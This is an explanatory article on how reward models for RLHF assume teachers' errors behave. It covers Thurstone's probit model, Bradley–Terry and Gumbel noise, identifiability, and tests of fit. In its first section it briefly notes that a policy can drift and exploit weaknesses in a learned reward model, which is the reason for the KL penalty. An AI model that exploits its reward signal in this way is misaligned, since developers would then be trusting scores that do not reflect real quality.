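# Gaussian noise in learning reward models from human feedback: whether the assumption holds and what other teacher errors do

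## What does it mean to say that a teacher's errors are Gaussian?

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's outputs or behaviours, fitted so that its scores agree with human judgements. Developers use reward models when they want a quality that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training language models, is built around them. The judgements come from teachers, who are people or sometimes models standing in for people. Teachers make mistakes, so anyone who fits a reward model to their judgements has to assume something about those mistakes. The oldest and simplest assumption is that the errors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Under this assumption, the errors are zero on average, independent of one another,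 of the same typical size everywhere and rarely extreme.

### How a reward model is learned

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

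Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the second step with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The teacher preferred the second answer, and the comparison records only that preference. To turn such records into scores, developers usually take a language model, remove its output layer and attach a small component that returns a single number. They then train this network until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. Teachers can also give numerical ratings, written critiques or demonstrations, but developers usually use comparisons.

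In the third step the language model is the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses outputs. Its training maximises

average learned reward − τ × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model, and τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against a policy that drifts too far and exploits weaknesses in the reward model. The true reward, meaning the value a judgement ought to report before any error enters, appears nowhere in this objective. Whatever the teachers' errors have done to the learned reward, the policy trains on it.

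### From perceived value to the probit model

The usual way to bring error into the picture is to suppose that a teacher responds to a perceived value:

perceived value = true reward + error.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considered how people compare weights, shades of grey and handwriting samples. The same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each item makes fluctuates around a typical value.

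The error term can also represent differences in taste between teachers. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes a model in which each option has a public utility that everybody shares and a private utility that differs from person to person, and the private utility acts as the noise. Two teachers who disagree may then both be reporting their own preferences correctly. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation, so "error" in these models covers both lapses of attention and differences in taste.

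Suppose now that a teacher compares items A and B and picks the one with the higher perceived value. A wins when

reward(A) + error(A) > reward(B) + error(B),

or, rearranged, when error(B) − error(A) is smaller than the reward gap, reward(A) − reward(B). If both errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s, their difference is Gaussian too. Its mean is zero, and because the variances of independent quantities add, its variance is 2s² and its standard deviation s√2. So

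P(A preferred to B) = Φ(gap / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is the probit model, also called Thurstone's model. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) contains the same derivation, there to simulate a fallible user who compares two configurations.

The link function converts a reward gap into a probability of preference, and Φ, suitably scaled, is one such function. Zhang and Ying require only that a link function stay between 0 and 1, rise strictly with the gap, and equal one half when the gap is zero. Different assumptions about the errors lead to different functions that meet these requirements.

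### The logistic assumption behind most reward models

The link function in ordinary use comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and its errors are not Gaussian. They follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel error with unit scale, added to a true reward r, produces a perceived value that falls below x with probability exp(−e^(r−x)). To find how often A beats B, take each value x that A might reach, multiply its probability density by the chance that B falls below x, and add up over all x:

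P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e^(a−x) exp(−e^(a−x)) exp(−e^(b−x)) dx,

with a and b for the two true rewards. Substituting u = e^(−x) turns the integral into ∫ e^a exp(−(e^a + e^b)u) du from zero to infinity, which equals

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

The last expression is the logistic function, usually written σ(gap). *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves the same result. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal scale has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and symmetric like the Gaussian but has somewhat heavier tails.

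Logistic comparisons do not imply Gumbel errors. According to *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, other error distributions for single items yield exactly the same probabilities for pairs. A developer who adopts Bradley–Terry therefore assumes a specific shape for the difference between two errors, but assumes less about each error alone.

Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. The training loss is −log σ(score of the chosen item − score of the rejected item), averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Lambert calls this the most common kind of reward model, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that most RLHF algorithms with a reward model adopt it. So most reward models for language models assume logistic noise,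 which closely resembles Gaussian noise but is not the same. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the preference for the logistic form to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

Gaussian errors and Bradley–Terry can be compared by the share of correct labels they produce, meaning labels that pick the item with the higher true reward. Gaussian errors with s = 1 give Φ(1/√2), or 76%, correct labels at a reward gap of 1 and 98% at a gap of 3. Bradley–Terry with unit scale gives 73% and 95%. Part of the difference comes from units, because the unit logistic distribution is wider than the difference of two unit Gaussians. The last column below therefore rescales the logistic curve to match the Gaussian one at a gap of 1.

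| Reward gap | Gaussian errors, s = 1 | Bradley–Terry, unit scale | Bradley–Terry, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| 2 | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

After rescaling, the Gaussian and logistic models barely differ on close comparisons, but they differ substantially when one option is much better than the other. At a gap of 5, the Gaussian model predicts that about one label in 4,900 is reversed, and the rescaled logistic model predicts about one in 320.

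### Five claims in one word

Calling a teacher's errors Gaussian combines several assumptions, and some can hold when others fail. Replacing the Gaussian with a logistic distribution changes only the assumption about how thick the tails are. How the errors affect the learned reward depends on which assumption fails.

Zero mean means that the teacher's errors cancel in the long run. A teacher who overrates every item by the same amount violates this assumption, but comparisons are unaffected because the excess cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Comparisons are distorted by systematic errors, which go in the same direction whenever an item has a certain property. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but B is longer and the teacher overrates long answers by 1.5. With s = 1, the teacher then picks A only 36% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain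 that B is better.

Independence has two parts. The errors on the two items in a comparison might be linked, and Thurstone described how. A generous mood lifts both specimens at once, which makes the errors move together; a contrast effect, where one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, pushes them apart. His general law allows for this by giving the difference a standard deviation of

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

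where s₁ and s₂ are the spreads for the two items and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both spreads equal to 1 and a gap of 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of correct labels from 76% to 84%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 72%. The other part concerns errors across separate judgements. If ten teachers err independently, the error in their average rating shrinks by a factor of √10. If they all misread a prompt in the same way, the shared part of the error survives any amount of averaging.

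Equal spread means that every item is equally hard to judge and every teacher equally careful. Slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* lecture, which apply the Gumbel version to people choosing between cars, buses and trains, require the same scale parameter for all options and all individuals. Thurstone treated equal spread across items as a simplification for "rather coarse scaling", and *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of how it can mislead. Three specimens A, B and C have spreads in the ratio 4 : 6 : 9, and each step up in value equals the spread of the lower specimen. The step from B to C is therefore 1.5 times as large as the step from A to B, yet judges favour the better specimen 71% of the time in both cases. A model with equal spreads would assign the two steps the same size.

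Teachers can differ in the same way. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each judge an accuracy factor γ and uses Φ(γ × gap) as the probability that the judge prefers the better option. For a gap of 1, a judge is right 84% of the time with γ = 1, 69% with γ = 0.5 and 50% with γ = 0.

Symmetry means that a teacher is as likely to overrate an item by some amount as to underrate it by that amount. A comparison depends on the difference between two errors, which is symmetric if the errors are independent and have the same distribution, even if each is skewed. This is why skewed Gumbel errors produce a symmetric logistic curve, and why the general link function F in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t). A rating contains only one error, so any skew remains.

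Finally, Gaussian errors have thin tails, which means that large errors are very rare. A Gaussian error exceeds five standard deviations in either direction about once in 1.7 million judgements, while a logistic error with the same standard deviation does so about once in 4,300. Both distributions are light-tailed, because their extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. Zhang and Ying mention a preference model based on one such distribution, the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

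### What a rating records and a comparison leaves out

The same error affects different kinds of feedback differently. If a teacher misreads an answer with a true reward of 2 as being worth 8 and then rates it, the rating includes the full error of 6. Under Gaussian errors, the most probable reward function is the one that minimises the squared distance to the ratings, so a single rating that is far off can change the fitted function a lot.

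If the teacher instead compares that answer with a rival whose true reward is 3 and whose perceived value is accurate, the label is reversed, whether the teacher perceives the misread answer's value as 3.1 or 300. If the rival's true reward were 1, the error would not change the label, because the misread answer is better anyway. A comparison records only which item won, so a single error can at most reverse one label, and the label doesn't show how large the error was.

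A comparison also discards legitimate information. Adding a constant to every reward changes no label, so the general level of reward is unrecoverable. The size of a gap between two rewards is recoverable only through noise. If 76 of 100 independent labels favour A, the probit model with s = 1 implies a gap of about 1, since √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.76) ≈ 1. If all 100 favour A, the formula returns an infinite gap, because the labels show that A is better but set no upper limit on the gap. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a method for noiseless preferences that treats the labels as constraints on the order of the items. Under Bradley–Terry or the probit model, by contrast, the assumed noise determines how agreement rates are converted into gaps, so if that assumption is wrong, the gaps are wrong even where the order is right.

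Preference probabilities don't determine the scale of the rewards. Fang and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian model in which every answer has its own mean reward and its own spread. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids the problem by fixing the noise scale in advance, in effect measuring reward in units of the teacher's assumed error.

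Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add a little rating information. Each answer gets two coarse labels for whether its perceived value clears a low threshold and a high one, much like sorting answers into bad, normal and good. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer clears the first in 84% of judgements and the second in 50%, its mean perceived value must be 2, because half the perceived values lie on each side of 2. The standard deviation must also be 2, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, which here is 0. In their experiments, the extra labels came from existing reward models and from scores by language models or human annotators, so the units are only as reliable as those sources.

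Lambert reports, however, that even when teachers rate answers or say how strongly they prefer one, developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss required a wider score gap where the recorded preference was stronger, so an answer rated 5 against one rated 2 would add a margin of 3. Meta removed the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) tried to learn a whole distribution of reward for each answer, but binary labels held too little information for this. They used the scores of an already trained reward model instead, after discarding the roughly 25% of the data where that model disagreed with the human label. Those scores had also come from comparisons, with the noise assumption already built in.

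## What is the case for assuming Gaussian noise?

Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment gave psychologists a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* applies it to the seriousness of crimes. According to *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Thurstone paired 19 offences in all 171 possible ways and asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to judge which offence in each pair was worse. The larger the share of students who judged one offence worse than another, the further apart the two were on the resulting scale.

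Thurstone's scale describes opinion, and he conceded that the students' ranking might be quite wrong by an objective standard. An item's value on the scale is the average of the impressions it makes, so errors around that value average zero by definition. Developers of reward models want the true reward, and errors around that might not average zero.

### Why Thurstone chose the normal curve

For a single judge, normality was also a matter of definition. Thurstone had no independent measure of the excellence of handwriting, so he could choose the spacing of his scale, and he chose the spacing that makes repeated impressions of the same specimen normally distributed. Critics found this suspicious. One of them, Stevens, called such a procedure "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales" (quoted in Adams and Messick, 1957, *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired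 Comparisons Scaling Models*).

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone wrote that the normal distribution "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for." The test is possible because several items have to share one scale. Stretching the scale can make any single item's distribution normal, but the same stretch must also make every other item's distribution normal.

Adams and Messick worked out the test for judges who sort items into ordered categories. For each item, the test takes the share of judgements that fall below each category boundary and converts it to the matching point on the standard normal curve. If the model is right, one item's points are a linear function of another's. For example, if 16%, 50% and 84% of judgements place item A below three successive boundaries, its points are −1, 0 and 1. Shares of 16%, 31% and 50% for item B give −1, −0.5 and 0. B's points rise half as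 much as A's at each step, so the model fits. If B's shares were 16%, 31% and 84%, its points would be −1, −0.5 and 1, and no spacing of the boundaries could make both items normal.

The evidence at the time was favourable but incomplete. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone reported that the normal curve fit reasonably well in most of his experiments but failed for certain stimuli. In the 1927 paper, he admitted that nobody had yet shown that it fit better than every alternative.

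### From the general law to Case V

The general law says that

reward gap = x × √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂),

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of judgements favouring the first item. As in the previous section, s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the two errors and ρ is their correlation. Thurstone described five cases, each simpler than the last or easier to apply.

| Case | What it assumes | What it gives up | Unknowns for n items |
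|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions, the same correlation for every pair | Mood and contrast effects that vary from pair to pair | 2n − 1 |
| II | Many judges, one judgement of each pair per judge | The difference between one person's wavering and disagreement between people | 2n − 1 |
| III | No correlation | Mood and contrast effects altogether | 2n − 2 |
| IV | Spreads that differ only slightly | Accuracy when some items are far more ambiguous than others | 2n − 2 |
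| V | Equal spreads | All differences in ambiguity | n − 1 |

Case II matters most for preference datasets that pool many teachers. In this case, normality is no longer a definition but an assumption about the group. Thurstone thought the assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions. His condition was that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

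Thurstone defended Case III by arguing that contrast effects are weak between complex specimens and between specimens of similar quality. Case IV replaces the square root with (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which makes the equations linear. This helped people calculating by hand. The approximation is 2% too low for spreads of 1 and 1.5, and 11% too low for spreads of 1 and 3. Thurstone expected Case IV to be the most useful of the five.

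Case V, the probit model, assumes that all items have equal spreads, so people label a pair correctly more often when the gap between the items is larger. With unequal spreads, the reverse can happen. Two items 1 apart, each with a spread of 0.5, are labeled correctly 92% of the time, while two items 2 apart, each with a spread of 2, are labeled correctly 76% of the time. Thurstone wrote that the assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test", and his later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, describes a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

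### Many small influences

The most familiar reason to expect Gaussian errors is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent influences with finite variance is approximately Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions, as long as each contributes only a small part of the total variance. A teacher's view of an answer might depend on tiredness, the previous answer, a half-remembered fact and much else. If 25 independent influences each push the perceived value up or down by 0.2 with equal probability, the total error has a standard deviation of 1 and its distribution is close to a bell curve.

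Adding one large influence can make the errors far from Gaussian. If half the teachers like bullet points and rate an answer that uses them 3 too high, while the other half dislike them and rate it 3 too low, the errors gather around +3 and −3. Only about 2% of judgements then land within 1 of the true reward, compared with 25% under a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. Thurstone excluded this kind of split group, which is easy to imagine among people who judge chatbot answers.

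A different problem arises when many judgements share an influence. Suppose the written instructions lead every teacher to mark down cautious answers. The remaining errors may be Gaussian, but every judgement of a cautious answer has the same bias. The central limit theorem concerns the shape of the distribution of the total error in one judgement, so it gives no reason to believe that errors in separate judgements are independent or average zero.

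The theorem also assumes that a teacher's impressions add together. If a teacher instead responds only to the strongest of many impressions, the error is a maximum rather than a sum. The maximum of many independent Gaussian quantities approaches a Gumbel distribution, and Gumbel errors lead to the Bradley–Terry model. A similar argument therefore supports the logistic link, and choosing between Gaussian and Gumbel noise would require knowing how teachers combine their impressions.

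### Errors that average out

Another argument is that the errors hardly matter because they cancel. As the previous section noted, the average of independent errors with zero mean does shrink with the square root of the number of ratings. Because this holds for any error distribution with finite variance, it's a good reason to collect more labels but not to assume Gaussian noise in particular.

Averaging helps with comparisons too, but estimating a large gap as precisely as a small one takes many more labels. Thurstone noted that observed shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable as measures of distance. With 100 labels per pair and s = 1, his formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 for the gap implied by 55%, and 0.53 for the gap implied by 99%.

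For the systematic error that averaging leaves behind, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula in a setting where a language model labels many examples cheaply and people label only a few. Their formula concerns the gradient, which is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. If training uses only the language model's labels, the expected squared error of the gradient is

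B² + v/N,

where B is the bias that this teacher introduces, v is the variance contributed by a single label and N is the number of labels. Take B = 0.2 and v = 1. Ten thousand labels give an error of 0.0401, and a million give 0.040001. Twenty-five unbiased human labels with the same variance would do as well, since 1/25 = 0.04.

Frankel and colleagues list a preference for long answers and for flattery among the known biases of language models used as judges. In one experiment they varied the teacher's bias directly. The best results came from relying almost entirely on the teacher's labels when it had no bias, and from mixing in the human labels when its bias was 0.5.

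### Convenient formulas

Gaussian errors make some calculations easy. When the errors in ratings are Gaussian, fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, because the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is (rating − reward)²/(2s²) plus a constant, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. Software for least squares is fast and widely available. Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, rely on this when they learn a user's tastes by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights.

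Uncertainty is just as easy to track. Suppose a developer's initial belief about a reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and ratings have an error variance of 4. A single rating of 5 would move the estimate to 2.5 and halve the variance, while four ratings averaging 5 would move the estimate to 4. Gaussian-process preference learning extends this to many items by treating their rewards as jointly Gaussian. Similar items are expected to have similar rewards, so rating one item also updates the estimates for similar ones. If the rating errors are Gaussian, a matrix formula gives the updated belief exactly.

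For comparisons, the updated belief is no longer Gaussian, so developers have to approximate it. But if the current belief about a gap has mean m and variance v, the probit model still gives a simple formula for the predicted probability of preference, Φ(m/√(2s² + v)). With m = 1 and s = 1, raising v from 0 to 2 lowers the prediction from 76% to 69%. The logistic model has no equally simple formula.

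All this is a reason to use the assumption, but it isn't evidence about how teachers err. The assumption can also let one mistake distort the estimate. In the example above, a mistaken rating of 50 would move the estimate to 25, because the formula shifts the estimate halfway to any single rating, however implausible. When developers train large networks on comparisons, as most now do, Bradley–Terry is the more convenient choice because the logistic loss has a simple derivative.

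### Probit and logistic curves look alike

Someone who doubts the Gaussian assumption might still accept it as an approximation to the logistic one. Φ(z) and σ(1.702z) never differ by more than about one percentage point. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of labels, so the choice hardly matters for predicting close comparisons.

It matters more in training, because the loss uses the logarithm of the probability. Consider a pair that the current reward model scores far apart, and a label that favours the lower-scored item. The loss from that one label is:

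| Scored gap (s = 1) | Probit loss | Logistic loss, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 12.0 |

For large gaps, the probit loss grows with the square of the gap, while the logistic loss grows only in proportion to it. One careless label on an easy comparison can therefore affect a probit model much more than a logistic one. The argument that the two models resemble each other holds for datasets of close comparisons with few gross mistakes, and weakens as either condition fails.

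### Where reward-learning work assumes it

Researchers use Gaussian noise in reward learning in several ways, often without making any claim about people. Gopalakrishnan and Soni tested their method on a simulated user whose ratings depended on about 10% of 200 possible features and ranged from roughly −28 to 28. The simulator added Gaussian noise to each rating, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6, which the researchers deliberately set high. The learner then fitted the ratings with a method suited to Gaussian noise. Such an experiment can show that the method copes with a lot of Gaussian error, but not what would happen if users erred in some other way.

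A Gaussian formula can also describe something other than an error added to a reward. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, use one for the chance that a trainer praises an action:

P(praise) = μ × exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the distance between the action and the one the trainer prefers, μ is the highest chance of praise and σ, here a number rather than the logistic function, sets how quickly praise fades. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the trainer praises the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. He and colleagues chose this curve "due to its simplicity" and mention Cauchy and logistic curves as alternatives. They also had 40 people train a virtual dog to catch rats, and they report that their method still works when trainers don't follow the Gaussian pattern. That is evidence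 of tolerance to a wrong model, which is more useful to a developer than a claim that the model is right.

More recently, Lochab and Zhang built Gaussian noise into a reward model by adding random Gaussian offsets to its training scores, so that it treats each score as approximate. The reward distributions the model learned were not all Gaussian. Their average kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a Gaussian, ranged from 2.56 on ordinary chat to 3.90 on difficult chat. These figures describe the trained model and not human error, because the training scores came from another reward model and the offsets from a random number generator.

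The 2026 model by Fang and colleagues comes closest to a claim about teachers. It gives every answer its own mean and spread, and its preference formula is Thurstone's Case III, so an answer that divides teachers can have a wide spread but not two separate peaks.

### The objection that people are not noisily rational

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner (2023) summarises his and Mennatallah El-Assady's broader criticism that most methods treat people as noisily rational. This means assuming that people have fixed preferences, are more likely to choose the better option and make unbiased mistakes of constant size. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The criticism applies equally to the probit model, which uses a different symmetric curve but also assumes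 fixed preferences and constant noise.

Lindner and El-Assady want models of feedback that are personal, contextual and adaptive. People differ in personality and in how well they know the task, so one noise level won't suit everyone. A doctor assessing an AI assistant's recommendation may take more care than someone using a phone assistant. A person's energy, motivation and understanding of the system also change during a session, so errors made close together may be related. These points challenge the assumptions of equal spread and independence more than the bell shape. The paper is a review and a research agenda, and it leaves open how much harm the simple models do in practice.

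The usual defense is that a wrong noise model can still produce the right ranking. Adams and Messick cite a study by Rozeboom and Jones in which departures from normality barely changed the scale values computed from judges' sorting. Suppose teachers follow the unit-scale Bradley–Terry model, and a developer with plenty of labels fits a probit model with s = 1. The probit model then estimates true reward gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 0.87, 1.67, 2.36 and 3.50. The order is correct, but the largest gap is about 4 times the smallest instead of 5 times.

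The correct order is enough for picking the best of several answers, but the sizes of the reward gaps also matter when training a policy, because the objective weighs each gain in reward against a KL penalty. The reply also holds only if the better item wins more than half of its comparisons. This condition fails for the teacher in the previous section who overrates long answers, and both the probit and the logistic model would learn the wrong order from that teacher.

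## Can preference labels show whether the noise is Gaussian?

Preference labels can show the shape of the noise only when teachers compare at least three items with one another many times. A typical record contains far fewer comparisons. In the PRISM example about the South African president, one teacher compared two answers to one prompt and gave one label.

Any link function can explain such a record. Suppose that 80% of teachers would prefer the answer that names Ramaphosa. The reward gap that produces this preference is 1.19 under Gaussian errors with s = 1, 1.39 under unit-scale Bradley–Terry, and 2.75 under unit-scale Cauchy errors. If every prompt comes with a single pair of answers, a flexible reward function can set each gap separately, so it can fit the choices under any smooth increasing link. The developer observes only one teacher's choice, not the 80%.

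Restricting the form of the reward function makes the link testable. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting Bradley–Terry becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Doubling every difference then doubles the reward gap, and the link determines how much the preference rate should rise. If the rate rises by a different amount, the test is hard to interpret because either the link or the choice of features could be wrong.

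Fang and colleagues proved that preference labels can't reveal the scale of the noise either. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) face the same problem in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where they learn an expert's probability distribution from comparisons, using the log of the probability density as the reward. They note that exact recovery requires knowing both the noise's family and its level. If one point is twice as probable as another and the learner assumes twice the true noise level, it doubles the difference in log density and estimates that the point is four times as probable.

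A wrong overall scale does little harm to the policy, because doubling both every reward and the KL penalty weight τ leaves the best policy unchanged. A wrong shape stretches large and small reward gaps by different factors, which no single value of τ can correct.

### Three items on one scale

With three items, the reward gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Two preference rates therefore predict the third, and the prediction depends on the link function. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

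If the errors are independent and Gaussian with equal spread, a preference rate of 80% corresponds to the point Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842 on the standard normal curve. Two such steps add up to 1.683, which corresponds to a preference rate of Φ(1.683) = 95.4%.

Under the logistic model, the odds multiply. If A beats B and B beats C, both at odds of 4 to 1, then A beats C at odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 94.1%.

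Under Cauchy errors, the link function is 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x is the gap in suitable units. A rate of 80% requires x = tan(0.3π) = 1.376. Doubling the gap gives x = 2.753 and a rate of 88.9%.

The three predictions are close, so telling them apart takes many labels. If the first two rates are known exactly, the number of labels needed on A against C is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

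where p₀ is the Gaussian prediction and p₁ the rate that actually holds. This gives an 80% chance of rejecting the Gaussian model at the 5% significance level. For a logistic truth, the numerator is 0.609 and the difference is 0.0127, so n is about 2,300. For a Cauchy truth, n is about 110.

In practice the developer also has to estimate the first two rates. If all three pairs get the same number of labels, the requirement rises to roughly 4,200 per pair for the logistic case and 180 per pair for the Cauchy case.

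The choice of items matters a lot. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates and also covers exponential errors. The difference between two such errors has a Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C: Gaussian | Logistic | Laplace | Cauchy | Labels to tell Gaussian from logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.4% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 730,000 |
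| 70% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 2,300 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 1,100 |

Labels on close pairs are nearly useless for telling whether the noise is Gaussian, because the evidence about its tails comes from the occasional mistakes teachers make on easy pairs. Developers tend to want labels on close pairs, though, since they don't already know the answer to those.

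### Other explanations for the same rates

Even a decisive result would not settle whether the errors are Gaussian, because the 95.4% prediction also assumes equal spreads and uniform teachers. If all errors are Gaussian but B is easier to judge than A and C, its errors might have a spread of 0.85 while theirs have a spread of 1. If A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time, A then beats C 94.1% of the time, as the logistic model predicts. Reducing B's spread to 0.23 reproduces the Cauchy prediction.

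Careless teachers can have a similar effect. Suppose one label in five is a coin flip and the rest follow the equal-spread Gaussian model. For the pooled rate to be 80%, the careful labels must favour the better item 87.5% of the time. The model then predicts that 98.9% of the careful labels comparing A with C will favour the better item, and the coin flips lower the pooled rate to 89.1%. A developer who saw that figure might conclude that the noise is Cauchy.

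Comparing more items helps separate these explanations. *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) notes that k items give k(k − 1)/2 preference rates, while a Gaussian model with unequal spreads has 2k − 2 unknowns. Four items give six rates and six unknowns, so no rates are left to test the model. Five items give ten rates and eight unknowns, leaving two to test the model. If the correlations between errors can also vary, the unknowns outnumber the rates, and Mosteller called the problem hopeless.

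### Mosteller's test of fit

Mosteller's test concerns Case V, the version with equal spreads, and also allows equal correlations. It extends the three-item calculation to any number of items. The analyst converts each observed preference rate to a point on the normal curve, averages these points to place the items on a scale, and uses the scale to predict each rate. The analyst then measures how far the observed rates are from the predicted ones.

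Rates near 50% vary more by chance than rates near 100%, so Mosteller first turned each rate p into an angle, θ = arcsin √p. Measured in degrees, the angle has a variance of about 821/n for n comparisons, almost regardless of p. The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (fitted θ − observed θ)² / (821/n),

with (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. Two items give zero degrees of freedom, because the model can always fit a single rate perfectly. Three items give one.

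Mosteller illustrated the method with the American League baseball season of 1948. The items were eight teams, and each pair met about 22 times. The statistic was 14.78, which chance alone would exceed between 80% and 90% of the time, so the model fit well. Other baseball data tended to fit too well, possibly because each rate mixed home and away games. A team that wins 25% of its games at one venue and 75% at the other averages 50%, but its number of wins in n games has a variance of 3n/16, compared with n/4 for the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. A fixed panel of teachers with stable but different tastes would reduce the variance in the same way, and models would then pass the test too easily.

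A good fit is also weak evidence because the test often misses departures from the model. For three closely matched items with 48 comparisons per pair, Mosteller calculated that moving one preference rate 12.5 percentage points away from the value consistent with the model raises the chance of rejecting the model from 5% to only 16%. The Gaussian and Cauchy predictions in the 80% example differ by only about 6.5 points.

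Mosteller expected the test to be very poor at detecting non-normal errors. He thought this didn't matter, because he regarded normality as "more in the nature of a computational device than anything else". He cared more about whether the items lie on a single scale, and the test is more sensitive to that. The test can also miss unequal spreads. In an earlier part of the same series, Mosteller showed that if one item has an unusual spread, Case V misplaces that item but spaces all the others correctly.

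### From the link function back to the errors

If a developer did establish the link function, they would still have to work out what it implies about the errors on individual items. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), John Yellott considered models with independent errors that have the same distribution for every item. He proved that two such models make the same predictions for pairs if and only if their error differences have the same distribution, up to a change of scale. Pairs therefore identify the distribution of the difference, from which the developer would have to infer the distribution of a single error.

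Preference labels can't identify most noise distributions. For example, Gumbel noise produces the logistic link, but so does a different distribution that Laha constructed and Yellott cites. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

The Gaussian is an exception. Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum or difference of two independent variables is Gaussian, each variable must be Gaussian too. A probit link therefore implies Gaussian errors, provided that the errors are independent. Thurstone apparently assumed this in 1927, before it had been proved.

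The proviso about independence is essential because a mood that shifts both perceived values equally cancels in the comparison. The mood could have any distribution without changing the labels. If that distribution weren't Gaussian, the error on each item wouldn't be Gaussian either, yet the labels would still fit the probit model perfectly. The mood would show up in ratings, because each rating includes it.

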